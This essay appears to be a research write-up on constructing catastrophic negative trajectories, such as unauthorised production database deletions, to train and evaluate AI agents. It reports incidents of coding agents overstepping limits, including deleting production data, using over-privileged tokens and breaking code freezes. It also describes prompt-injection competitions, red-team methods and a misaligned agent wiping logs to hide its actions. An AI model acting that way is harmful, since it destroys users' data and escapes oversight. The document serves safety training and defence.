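# Constructing catastrophic negative trajectories for training AI agents

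## What a catastrophic negative is and why the agent does not supply it

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell or a database client, and reading their results. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Developers train agents largely on trajectories that show behaviour they want more of. A negative trajectory shows behaviour that training should make less likely. A catastrophic negative is a negative trajectory in which the agent makes a tool call that the user did not authorise and that causes severe harm that is hard to reverse. Competent agents make such calls very rarely, so developers who want examples usually have to construct them.

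Suppose a user asks a coding agent to reset a company's staging database, the copy engineers use to test changes before release. The agent opens a configuration file and finds two sets of credentials, one for staging and one for the production database, which holds live customer records. In nearly every run, the agent connects to staging, drops the tables, loads fresh test data and reports back. In a rare run, it connects with the production credentials and issues the same commands. Real cases come close to this. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a coding agent that cleared database tables by running destructive tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one that wiped work on virtual machines the user had not named.

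Dropping the staging tables is also destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) defines a destructive call as one that cannot be undone because it removes data, reaches other people or moves money. Both resets fit this definition. They differ in the value of the data and whether the user gave permission, so searching for delete commands would not distinguish the catastrophe from the task the user asked for.

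An action's prefix is the part of the trajectory that comes before it. The two database runs can share almost all of their prefixes. The committing step is the single action at which the harm happens or becomes unavoidable, here the first drop command sent to the production server. *MobileGrail* (2026), a pipeline that builds unsafe phone-agent trajectories, finds this step by logging the effect of every action and picking the one whose effect exceeds what the user authorised. A matched pair is a catastrophic trajectory and a safe one that differ only in what makes the first catastrophic.

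### The arithmetic of a rare call

A policy is the trained model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. When the agent can see both sets of credentials, its policy might assign probability 0.999 to using the staging credentials and 0.001 to using the production credentials. If one training episode in a hundred reaches such a prefix, the agent makes the catastrophic call in 0.01 × 0.001 of all episodes, or one in 100,000.

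If an agent makes a fatal call in one of every 100,000 episodes, a training run of 20,000 episodes contains 0.2 fatal calls on average. The probability that it contains none is (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or about 82%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 300,000 episodes, and collecting a hundred would take about ten million.

Those rates are invented, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measured ones. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had the new model produce that turn with simulated tools. A monitor then graded the result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,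 73 times (0.135%). OpenAI had reported 0.01% for the older GPT-5.5, but on a severity scale that is not directly comparable.

At 0.063%, 20,000 episodes would yield about 13 flagged runs. But level 3 also includes leaked code, disabled monitoring and misused credentials, and none of the four Astra cases that OpenAI describes involved deleted data. The rate of any one kind of catastrophe is an unknown fraction of the total, so one in 100,000 is plausible. At that rate, an agent that runs a million episodes a day would still make the call ten times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model can behave safely throughout a small test and still fail among billions of requests.

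### Why sampling gives no direct signal

Data are on-policy when the policy in training produced them, and off-policy when anything else did. REINFORCE, the basic on-policy algorithm, estimates how to change the policy from responses it has just sampled, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. For N sampled trajectories τ with rewards R, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ R(τ) ∇ log π(τ),

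where π(τ) is the probability the policy gives to the trajectory and ∇ marks the direction in which to move the model's parameters. Each trajectory in the sum pushes its own probability up or down according to its reward. A production reset that never happened has no term in the sum, and a reward of minus one million for it changes nothing.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a later method in the same family, samples a group of attempts at one task and scores each against the group's average. The score, or advantage, decides whether training makes the attempt more or less likely. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe attempts, without which it gives no training signal about safety. If an attempt is safe with probability s and the group has G attempts, that chance is 1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G. With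 s = 0.99999 and G = 16 it is 0.00016, or one group in about 6,250, and 20,000 episodes make only 1,250 groups. When all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task adds nothing to the update, as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out for tool-calling agents. In practice the attempts will differ in other ways, such as whether the test data loaded properly, so the agent keeps learning, but it doesn't learn which database to leave alone.

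Even when the agent makes the fatal call during training, raising the penalty helps only up to a point. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *TAP* (2026), a study of post-training against rare bad outcomes, shows that this limits the advantage of a lone violation in a group of G to √(G − 1) in size, however large the penalty. In a group of 16, the advantage is about −3.9 both for wiping a production database and for any lesser violation whose penalty is already much larger than the other reward differences in its group.

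This problem predates language-model agents. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) found that gradient information is scarce when significant events are rare. They studied rare rewards, but the same reasoning applies to rare catastrophes. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described a cycle in which agents learn to avoid catastrophic states, and so stop generating the examples they learned from, then forget those states under a new policy and drift back to them.

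*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a local procedure, which changes behaviour in the states the current model visits and does not directly act on prefixes it never reaches. Training can still affect behaviour on those prefixes indirectly, because all of a policy's actions share the same parameters. Training an agent to check a path before it deletes a file may well make the production reset less likely too, but it may not, and a training log with no production resets in it cannot show whether it did. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) reports flawed agent actions that survived GRPO training although their expected advantage was negative. Since even sampled actions can be hard to train away, it is risky to rely on side effects to suppress actions that are never sampled.

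Constructed examples supply the failures the agent rarely produces, but they are off-policy data. The standard correction for such data multiplies each example by the agent's probability of producing it, divided by the probability under the process that did produce it. If a script picks the production environment half the time at a prefix where the agent picks it once in a thousand, the weight for that choice is 0.002, and the example again has almost no effect on training. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that the ratio over a whole response can also grow or shrink exponentially with length. For constructed negatives to have a substantial effect, the training data therefore has to overstate how often the agent fails.

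### What a constructed negative is for

A constructed negative can be the rejected side of a preference pair. Training then compares two continuations of the same prefix (the staging reset and the production reset) and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the negative can be a trajectory with a negative reward. It can also train a separate guard model, which judges whether an agent's actions are safe, or a reward model, which scores the agent's runs during training. Kovalenko and Redchych lowered the probability of the bad action at the exact prefix where it occurs, though in their tests on small models this added nothing to fine-tuning on good examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, fine-tuned agents on failed runs with a line in the prompt marking them as failures. Those failures were wrong answers to mathematics and trivia-style questions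 rather than harmful actions, and whether they helped depended on which model had produced them.

Most published pipelines for catastrophic trajectories are used to train guard models. *AgentDoG* (2026) synthesises risky runs from a taxonomy of risks and a pool of more than 10,000 tools. Its successor, *AgentDoG2* (2026), injects risks into real harmless workflows. *StepGuard* (2026) builds an unsafe run and branches safe versions off the same prefix. AuraGen, a 2025 system described in *DRAFT* (2026), adds labelled risks to synthetic harmless runs. All four train guard models, as does *MobileGrail*.

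A good example for training a guard may not be good for training an agent. A guard learns to recognise a production reset from labelled trajectories, which can come from any source, and its builders can make half of them catastrophes. An agent has to become less likely to issue the reset call in its own manner, at prefixes it reaches by itself. A negative in a style the agent would never use may barely change that probability. Good results for a guard are therefore weak evidence that the same data would improve an agent.

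### When harder scenarios are enough

How often an agent makes catastrophic calls depends on its tasks as well as the agent itself. The one-in-100,000 figure assumed ordinary tasks, but a developer can change the tasks. Getting 100 examples from 20,000 episodes requires a failure rate of 0.5%. If the policy makes catastrophic calls at that rate or higher in some set of scenarios, the developer can collect enough examples by sampling, and they will be on-policy.

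The best evidence that such scenarios exist comes from a benchmark study that trained no agents. For *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) started with 157 recorded agent runs in which a risk arises during ordinary tool use, without an attacker. They cut each run where the risk first appears, and also cut 54 of them just before the risky action, then asked a model for its next thought and action. They varied the scenarios one property at a time: how harmful the action is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on the target, whether anyone can review the action first, and whether the action can be undone. Other edits made the risk harder to spot.

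The scenarios also come in two versions. In a safe-path version, at least one action fulfils the request as stated and avoids the risk. In a no-safe-path version, no action does both, so the agent has to stop, ask or propose something else. The database request as first described has a safe path because the agent can use the staging credentials. If the entry labelled "staging" actually points to the production server, the request has no safe path.

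This gave 1,249 items, which Shang and colleagues ran on 20 models, with a panel of three language models as judges. Frontier models acted unsafely on 5.4 to 7.4% of items when a safe path was available and on 26.8 to 40.0% when it was not. For general open-weight models, the range rose from 12.0–21.5% to 57.9–82.6%. Every model tested acted unsafely more often without a safe path. Removing the chance of review was especially effective, leading to unsafe behavior in 45 of the 86 cases where a model had been safe on the original scenario. At a failure rate of 30%, a group of 16 attempts includes both safe and unsafe ones more than 99% of the time, so the GRPO problem disappears.

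However, "unsafe" here is much broader than "catastrophic". It covers any action that causes, advances or fails to prevent the scenario's risk, and some unsafe actions only gathered information. The judges matched the human label on action safety in 66 of 84 checked cases. The test measures one decision after a prefix that someone else wrote, so it doesn't show how often the agent would reach that point on its own. The frontier group included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

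Vague instructions have a similar effect. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents underspecified requests for deployment and server work. "Reset the database", without saying which one, would be such a request. One configuration, the OpenCode agent running DeepSeek-v4, acted on the wrong target in 31.8% of runs and went beyond the proper scope in 44.4%. Across configurations, agents went ahead about as often when the possible damage was broad or irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it was limited (65.5%).

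At least one developer has elicited failures from the policy itself during training. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits mid-task. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The new model scored 0.76 on avoiding destructive actions, only slightly above its predecessor's 0.75.

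The approach also yields fewer failures as agents improve. In deliberately tricky workplace tasks that always left a safe route, OpenAI recorded destructive actions in 2.9% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate is well above the 0.5% bar, but Astra supplies almost no failures, at least on those tasks. *MobileGrail* describes the same obstacle with attacks on phone agents. Most attacks failed when the agent acted on its own, so a planner drafted the unsafe course of action for the agent to follow or ignore. Scenarios with no safe path teach an agent to stop when it cannot carry out a request safely, but failing to stop is a different mistake from picking the wrong credentials when the right ones were available. It seems sensible to try harder scenarios first, count the failures by type, and construct examples for the types that still have none.

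### Three sources and three ways to judge them

A red team of people or models can devise a situation and script or provoke the fatal call. A weaker model can work through the task and make the call itself, as can an uncensored model, which is one released or altered so that it seldom refuses harmful requests. An editor can also take a benign seed, meaning a harmless and successful trajectory, and make it destructive, for instance by replacing the staging address with the production address in one command. The person, model or program that produced a negative trajectory is its generator.

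The choice of generator affects how closely the negatives resemble failures the agent could commit (realism), how much they differ from one another (diversity), and how much of the range of possible catastrophes they cover (coverage). A set of negatives can easily have one of these properties and lack another. A thousand trajectories in which an agent resets a production database are diverse if the companies, table names and excuses vary, but they cover only one kind of catastrophe. Swapping one address in the agent's own transcript may produce a highly realistic negative, but a thousand negatives made this way can share an artefact, a trace of how they were made that lets a model recognise them without judging the action. For example, if the harmless trajectories never open the configuration file, the production address may appear only in the edited ones. A model can then score perfectly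 by looking for that address, and it will flag an agent that only reads the file.

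## Deciding which catastrophes to cover and what each record must contain

The two database resets show that a list of forbidden commands cannot serve as a list of catastrophes, and the same problem arises in ordinary cleanup work. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and a permission checker (a guard model that approves or blocks each call) allowed the deletion. When the researchers added a sentence limiting the request to the user's own files, the checker blocked the same command.

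Yang and colleagues collected 143 such out-of-scope actions from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In 132 of them, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. They could label these actions only because their benchmark includes an answer key of the objects each task may change. Anyone building negatives needs a similar key and should write it before generating anything.

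*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes the environment or reads something on a list of sensitive locations, such as stored keys. The definition was written for a benchmark of agents and has no threshold for harm, so it also covers deleting one stray notes file, which is not a catastrophe.

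### Writing the boundary down

The category "permanently deletes data" is hard to apply when labeling a few hundred tool calls. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) contains rules for a product that screens coding agents' actions. Each rule has a one-sentence definition followed by examples and counterexamples. The permanent-deletion rule covers removing any file with the `rm` command, even a generated file labeled safe in a comment, as well as emptying a file to zero bytes and deleting any selection of database rows, even a narrow one. It excludes moves to a recoverable trash folder, dry runs, overwriting a file with new content, and text that merely contains a delete command. Deleting Git branches falls under a separate rule.

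Beno's rules deliberately leave out permission. Under the instructions to the model, a destructive operation still counts as destructive when the user has consented to it. A developer can then assess permission and severity separately, as in the table of actions an agent might take after the request to reset staging.

| Action | Permanent deletion under Beno's rule | Authorised | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
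| Drop the staging tables | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drop the production tables | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete a folder of downloaded packages | Yes | No | No, a reinstall restores it |
| Save a script containing a drop command without running it | No | No | No |
| Delete a colleague's remote branch | No, another rule covers it | No | Yes, if it held the only copy of the work |
| Overwrite the only copy of the production credentials | No, this is replacement | No | Yes |

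The last two rows would be missing from any dataset that equated catastrophe with deletion.

Beno compared the longer rules with the short definitions by running guard models on synthetic tool calls. On all 23 models in the main comparison, adding the examples and counterexamples raised the share of hazards caught by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. One model, Jev 1.14, went from catching 89.3% of hazards to 98.2%, while the share of 252 harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Some of this gain arises because the labels follow the longer rules, and Beno acknowledges that a "miss" under the short definition may be a defensible narrower reading. That ambiguity is also a good reason to write the boundary down, since two generators given only the short definition could draw it in different places and produce contradictory negatives.

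### Four causes of the same call

The boundary determines which actions are catastrophic, but why the agent takes them also matters a great deal for training, because the cause shapes the prefix. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a guard model for its coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more to reach it than the user would approve. Anthropic classifies three cases from its internal incident log this way. One agent deleted remote Git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. In another example, adapted from the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching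 configuration files for other tokens instead of asking the user.

One cause is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far the damage will reach. It may think a shared resource is a test resource, or that someone else's branch is its own. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the agent follows them. The last cause is a misaligned model, typically one pursuing its own goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for misalignment.

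Overeager, mistaken, prompt-injected and misaligned agents can all end up running the same drop command on the production server. An overeager agent finds that the staging password has expired and uses the production credentials to finish the task. A mistaken agent assumes that a server named `db-main-2` is the staging copy. A prompt-injected agent follows a planted comment in the configuration file that gives the production address as the new staging address. A misaligned agent might wipe the server to destroy logs of its earlier actions. Training on the prompt-injected version could teach an agent to distrust comments without teaching it how to handle an expired password.

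The causes also overlap. Anthropic classes the deleted branches as overeager, though misinterpreting an instruction could as easily be an honest mistake. In another of its examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name, but that job could have belonged to someone else. Labellers need a tie-breaking rule, and one that works for most cases is to call the cause a mistake if the agent would have stopped had it known the facts.

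Anthropic's permission rule treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. This is a cautious default for a guard that can send an agent back to try something safer. Applying the rule without exception to an agent's training data would label a lot of ordinary initiative as negative, so choosing negatives there has to rely more on the severity test.

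### From an incident report to a specification

Anthropic has only 52 examples in its test set of real overeager actions, because for each one its agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to catch and label it. Public incidents provide more cases, and one from April 2026 closely resembles the staging example.

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to manage web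 domains.

That token in fact gave access to everything in the account, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. One API call deleted the production volume. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API carried it out immediately. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

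To turn this into a specification, a developer keeps the conditions that made the event possible and lets everything else vary:

- The user has asked for work on staging only.
- Something in staging fails, and the failure looks fixable.
- A credential with far more power than the task needs is within reach.
- A single call with that credential destroys production data, and the user has no way to undo it.

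The company, hosting provider, error message and storage type can all vary. A generator could produce hundreds of different runs from these four lines, including one in which the staging password has expired and the agent uses the production credentials instead.

The specification should include the undo condition because that condition can change. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to its API, so the same call can now be undone within that time. A record that stored only the command would have the wrong label for the period either before or after the change.

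In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this among 487 sourced incidents. Replit's agent violated an explicit instruction, whereas PocketOS's agent crossed a limit implied by the task, so negatives based on the Replit case need an explicit prohibition in the prefix, perhaps many steps before the destructive call.

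Incident reports omit details that the generator has to fill in. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of their 487 records, and too few sources covered reversibility for them to analyse it. Incident counts are also a poor guide to how many negative trajectories of each kind to make, because they depend on who publishes reports and nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

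The registry is more useful for finding omissions. It contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, all of which have an attacker's instruction in a tool result. These cases fit only three of the registry's twelve types of system. A developer who used them as seeds would get about a thousand negative trajectories but no example of the PocketOS or Replit failure.

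### Sampling from a taxonomy

Incident reports cover only what has happened and come to light. A taxonomy can cover more, because a program can combine its categories in ways that nobody has reported. The guard-model pipeline *AgentDoG* labels each risk along three dimensions: 8 risk sources (where the danger comes from), 14 failure modes (what the agent does wrong) and 10 kinds of real-world harm. For the production reset, the labels might be internal reasoning failure, over-privileged action and harm to system integrity.

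For each run, the pipeline draws one category from each dimension independently. It also sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely and picks candidate tools from its large library. A planner then writes a step-by-step task and marks where the risk enters, and other models fill in the messages and tool results. The dataset has over 100,000 runs. Automatic checks reject about 48% of what the pipeline generates, often because the run doesn't match its assigned labels.

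There are 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, but they are not equally useful for training an agent not to make catastrophic calls. Most overeager behaviour, many honest mistakes and any misaligned goal would fall under just one of the 8 risk sources, the agent's own internal failures. Five of the 14 failure modes concern harmful text rather than actions. If combinations were drawn evenly, only about 8% of runs (1/8 × 9/14) would pair an internal failure with a harmful action. That would still be about 8,000 runs out of 100,000, but a developer who used the same scheme for a set of 3,000 would get only about 240. A larger tool library doesn't change this, because a new tool improves coverage only if it makes a new kind of damage possible.

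*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, expands the scheme to 15 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. Its additions for coding agents include malicious instructions in repository files and destructive changes to the workspace. After generating the data, the pipeline rebalances it. It counts how often each category and each combination of source, failure mode and harm occurs, discards some examples from the overrepresented ones, and keeps rare examples if the run clearly supports their labels.

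Discarding common examples cannot create rare ones, though, and a later step works against balance by keeping only the 1,000 or so examples whose effect on the model's parameters best matches the desired guard behaviour. The expanded taxonomy has 3,465 combinations, so more than two thirds of them must have no examples. The guard trained on this small set still performed well, with 92.2% accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs. A guard can perhaps generalise from a few clear examples of each category. Whether an agent's policy would do the same is unknown, because the project trained its agents on safe runs and on reward scores from the guard, with no negative trajectories.

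Fine categories are also hard for models to assign correctly. The best *AgentDoG 1.5* model named the correct failure mode for only 27.5% of unsafe runs, and GPT-5.4 did so for 13.5%. If models can't tell the categories apart, counts per category mean little, so a small team is better off with a few broad categories.

### A coverage grid

The catastrophes can be arranged in a grid with three dimensions. The first is Anthropic's four causes. The second is the kind of damage: destroyed data, leaked secrets, broken services, weakened security or lost money. The third is whether the committing step comes at the start, middle or end of the run. Position matters because an agent that checks its target carefully on the first call may be less careful after forty steps and two errors. The grid has 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells, so 3,000 negative trajectories spread evenly would put 50 in each.

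Without instructions on which catastrophes to produce, a generator will not cover them evenly. Suppose that 70% of its catastrophes come from prompt injection, 15% from overeager behaviour, 10% from mistakes and 5% from misaligned goals. Suppose also that 60% destroy data, 24% leak secrets, 10% break a service, 4% weaken security and 2% lose money. An even split of the 3,000 negatives would put 150 in each combination of cause and harm. If cause and harm are independent, the negatives are instead distributed as follows, summed over the three positions.

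| | Destroyed data | Leaked secrets | Broken service | Weakened security | Lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1,260 | 504 | 210 | 84 | 42 |
| Overeager behaviour | 270 | 108 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Honest mistake | 180 | 72 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Misaligned model | 90 | 36 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

Now suppose that the generator also tends to end runs on the disaster, with 70% of committing steps at the end, 20% in the middle and 10% at the start. The fullest of the 60 cells then holds 882 negatives, 29% of the set. Half the cells have an expected count below ten. The emptiest cell, a misaligned agent that loses money at the start of a run, has an expected count of 0.3, so the generator would have to write 100,000 negatives to put ten there.

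Capping each cell at 50 after generation would cut the set from 3,000 to about 1,170 and still leave 46 cells short. It is more efficient to assign the cell first and have the generator write a trajectory that fits it, as *AgentDoG* does with its risk categories. Each cell's quota should count only negatives that survive checking. At *AgentDoG*'s 52% survival rate, 50 usable negatives take about 96 attempts, but a cell with a 10% survival rate needs 500.

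When there are too many properties for a full grid, Latin-hypercube sampling can be used instead. It divides each property's range into equal parts and draws equally from each part, without filling every combination. Qu and colleagues use it to vary five properties of their scenarios, including prompt style and how clearly the task's limits are stated. This sampling would correct the generator's bias toward injection and late disasters, but it can still miss particular combinations.

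An even grid is only a starting point. Some cells may not apply to a given agent, such as lost money for an agent without access to payments. Cells that harder scenarios already fill need fewer constructed examples, and cells with severe damage need more. Cells for misaligned goals rest on guesswork about how such an agent would act, so letting them fill a quarter of the set would be unwise.

### What each record contains

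Qu and colleagues store each scenario as five items: the prompt, the available tools and the state they act on, tests for task completion and for forbidden actions, the authorised scope, and the starting files. The record of a negative trajectory needs similar information about one run. The table gives a workable minimum, filled in for an overeager version of the running example.

| Field | Contents | Example |
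|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's exact words | "Reset the staging database and load fresh test data." |
| Permissions | What the agent may and may not change, and where it could have learned this | May rebuild staging; may not write to production; the request names staging |
| Prefix | Every message, tool call and tool result so far | The agent reads the configuration file; the staging login fails |
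| Candidate action | The complete call that training will make less likely | A drop command sent with the production credentials |
| Committing step | The position of the action that makes the harm unavoidable | Step 7, the candidate action itself |
| Consequence | What changed, and whether anyone could undo it | Customer tables gone; no backup since the previous night |
| Generator | The person, model or program, with its version and starting material | A named model, working from the PocketOS specification |
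| Matched safe version | A link to the paired run | The agent reports the failed login and stops |

Labels for cause, damage and position then place the record in the grid.

Each record needs a separate field for permissions because stating them in the request changes how agents behave. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Yang and colleagues added scope statements to 128 tasks, and none of their three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. If every training prompt listed what was off-limits, the agent would mostly practise obeying lists, which real users seldom write. The labeller should always see the permissions, but the agent should see them only where a real user would have stated them.

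The opposite error is to punish an agent for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing, as in most of Yang and colleagues' 143 cases. Such a negative could teach the agent to avoid deletion in general. The permissions field therefore records where the agent could have seen the rule. If the rule wasn't visible anywhere, the lesson is to ask before acting, and the matched safe version should show the agent doing so.

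The prefix has to include tool results, because a command often names its target only indirectly. A reset script may connect to whatever address an earlier step loaded, so the command looks the same whichever database it resets. Yang and colleagues tested guard models on commands that cancel a job by its number. The guards were given the rules, but they approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when earlier tool results were left out, and 4% when they were included. Beno's dataset has a third label, "unknown", for calls that the available evidence can't settle. A negative that would get this label should stay out of the training set until someone supplies the missing evidence.

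The candidate action and the committing step are usually the same step, but they can be different. An agent might set the production address as its default at step 4 and run the reset script at step 7. The agent can still correct its mistake after step 4, but step 7 is the catastrophe. A developer may want to train on either step, and training on a record that marks only the whole run as bad would also lower the probability of the harmless steps.

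## Having red teams write the catastrophe

The next step after writing a specification is to produce a run that fits it. A red team, whose job is to make a system fail, can write the situation that tempts the agent, the plan it follows, or the catastrophic action itself.

The red team can write only the situation and leave the actions to the agent. For the staging reset, it lets the staging password expire, leaves the production credentials in the same file and sets the agent to work. If the agent then wipes production, the choice and wording of the call are its own, so the negative is on-policy when that agent is the policy in training. The only doubt about realism is whether the situation would arise, and passwords do expire in practice. The drawback is a low yield. If the expired password raises the rate of production resets from one in 100,000 runs to one in 500, a hundred negatives still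 take 50,000 runs.

The red team can also supply a plan, such as trying the other credentials in the file if the first login fails. More runs will end in catastrophe, and the agent still writes its own commands, but the idea came from the red team. If the plan stays in the prefix, the transcript shows somebody telling the agent to do it, which comes close to permission. If the developer deletes the plan, the agent appears to do something unprompted that it would rarely do without the plan, so the data are off-policy even though the agent wrote them.

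Finally, the red team can type the drop command into the transcript. This always yields a catastrophe and can fill any cell of a coverage grid, but it is the least realistic option. A person might write a bare drop command where the agent would have run the project's reset script with the wrong environment name. Training would then suppress a command the agent would never have issued.

### Failures written by hand

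The best-documented attempt to have people write complete failures concerned a text classifier, which is closer to a guard model than to an agent. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave the classifier three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence. The classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence described a character being injured, and the researchers counted letting an injury through as the catastrophe.

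They trained a first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors typed in stories and watched the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these stories. In the third, the contractors had a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

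The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. Contractors who labelled them found injuries in only 46% of the handwritten stories and 62% of the tool-assisted ones. A developer who relied on the writers' judgment instead would have trained on many wrong labels.

An unaided contractor needed 20 minutes on average to beat the first classifier and 44 minutes to beat the last. With the tool, the averages were 13 and 26 minutes. So training about doubled the time needed to beat the classifier with methods like those it had trained on. Training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a fresh sample.

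Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later concluded that the original announcement had been too positive. The training hadn't reduced the rate of random failures. One researcher using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to write a gruesome death scene that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

Redwood Research traced part of the problem to its own instructions. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been cut the day before. It thought it should have rewarded severity instead. Someone paid to get a production reset past a guard model would probably write borderline cases too, for instance by having the agent drop a production table that might be an unused copy.

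The team also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so many of them found a simple trick and kept using it. The team suspected that the classifier had learned to spot artefacts of the attacks and had become stricter only on text that contained them. It proposed collecting examples in small batches and retraining after each one, so that examples with familiar artefacts would stop getting through and the writers would have to find new attacks.

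Redwood Research moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check. In most of the large red-teaming efforts for agents since then, people or programs have written the situation and a model has taken the catastrophic action.

### Competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two large public competitions of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, a month-long contest in spring 2025 with 44 scenarios, 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and over 62,000 succeeded, or one in 29.

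Participants could address the agent directly, as its user, or plant instructions in material it would read. In one direct scenario, a patient tries to get a medical clerk agent to hand over another patient's records. Because the user wants the harm, a successful run shows the agent breaking its operator's rules rather than exceeding what its user authorised. Planted instructions fit the database example better, and for prohibited actions they succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for direct requests.

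The second competition used only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about one in 31, succeeded. The organisers wrote a conversation in which a user had given the agent a harmless task. The participant then wrote one piece of text that the agent would read next, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action without mentioning it in its reply to the user.

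The 15 coding scenarios drew on transcripts from real coding tools and on copies of open-source projects. Attacks succeeded less often in these scenarios (2.5%) than in those with other kinds of tools (4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic transcripts may have looked more like the models' safety training data. If they are right, a red team using less realistic scenarios would collect extra failures that the agent would not commit in real work.

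Robust agents provide few examples of failure even under this much pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts (0.5%), and those failures came from only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. A developer training an agent as robust as Opus 4.5 would have no on-policy negatives for almost two thirds of the scenarios.

Attacks on weaker models would not be enough, because they may fail on more robust ones. When the organisers took a sample of successful attacks and replayed them on every model, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, depending on the model. It therefore makes sense to have a red team attack the most robust agent available, then replay the successful attacks on the agent in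 training.

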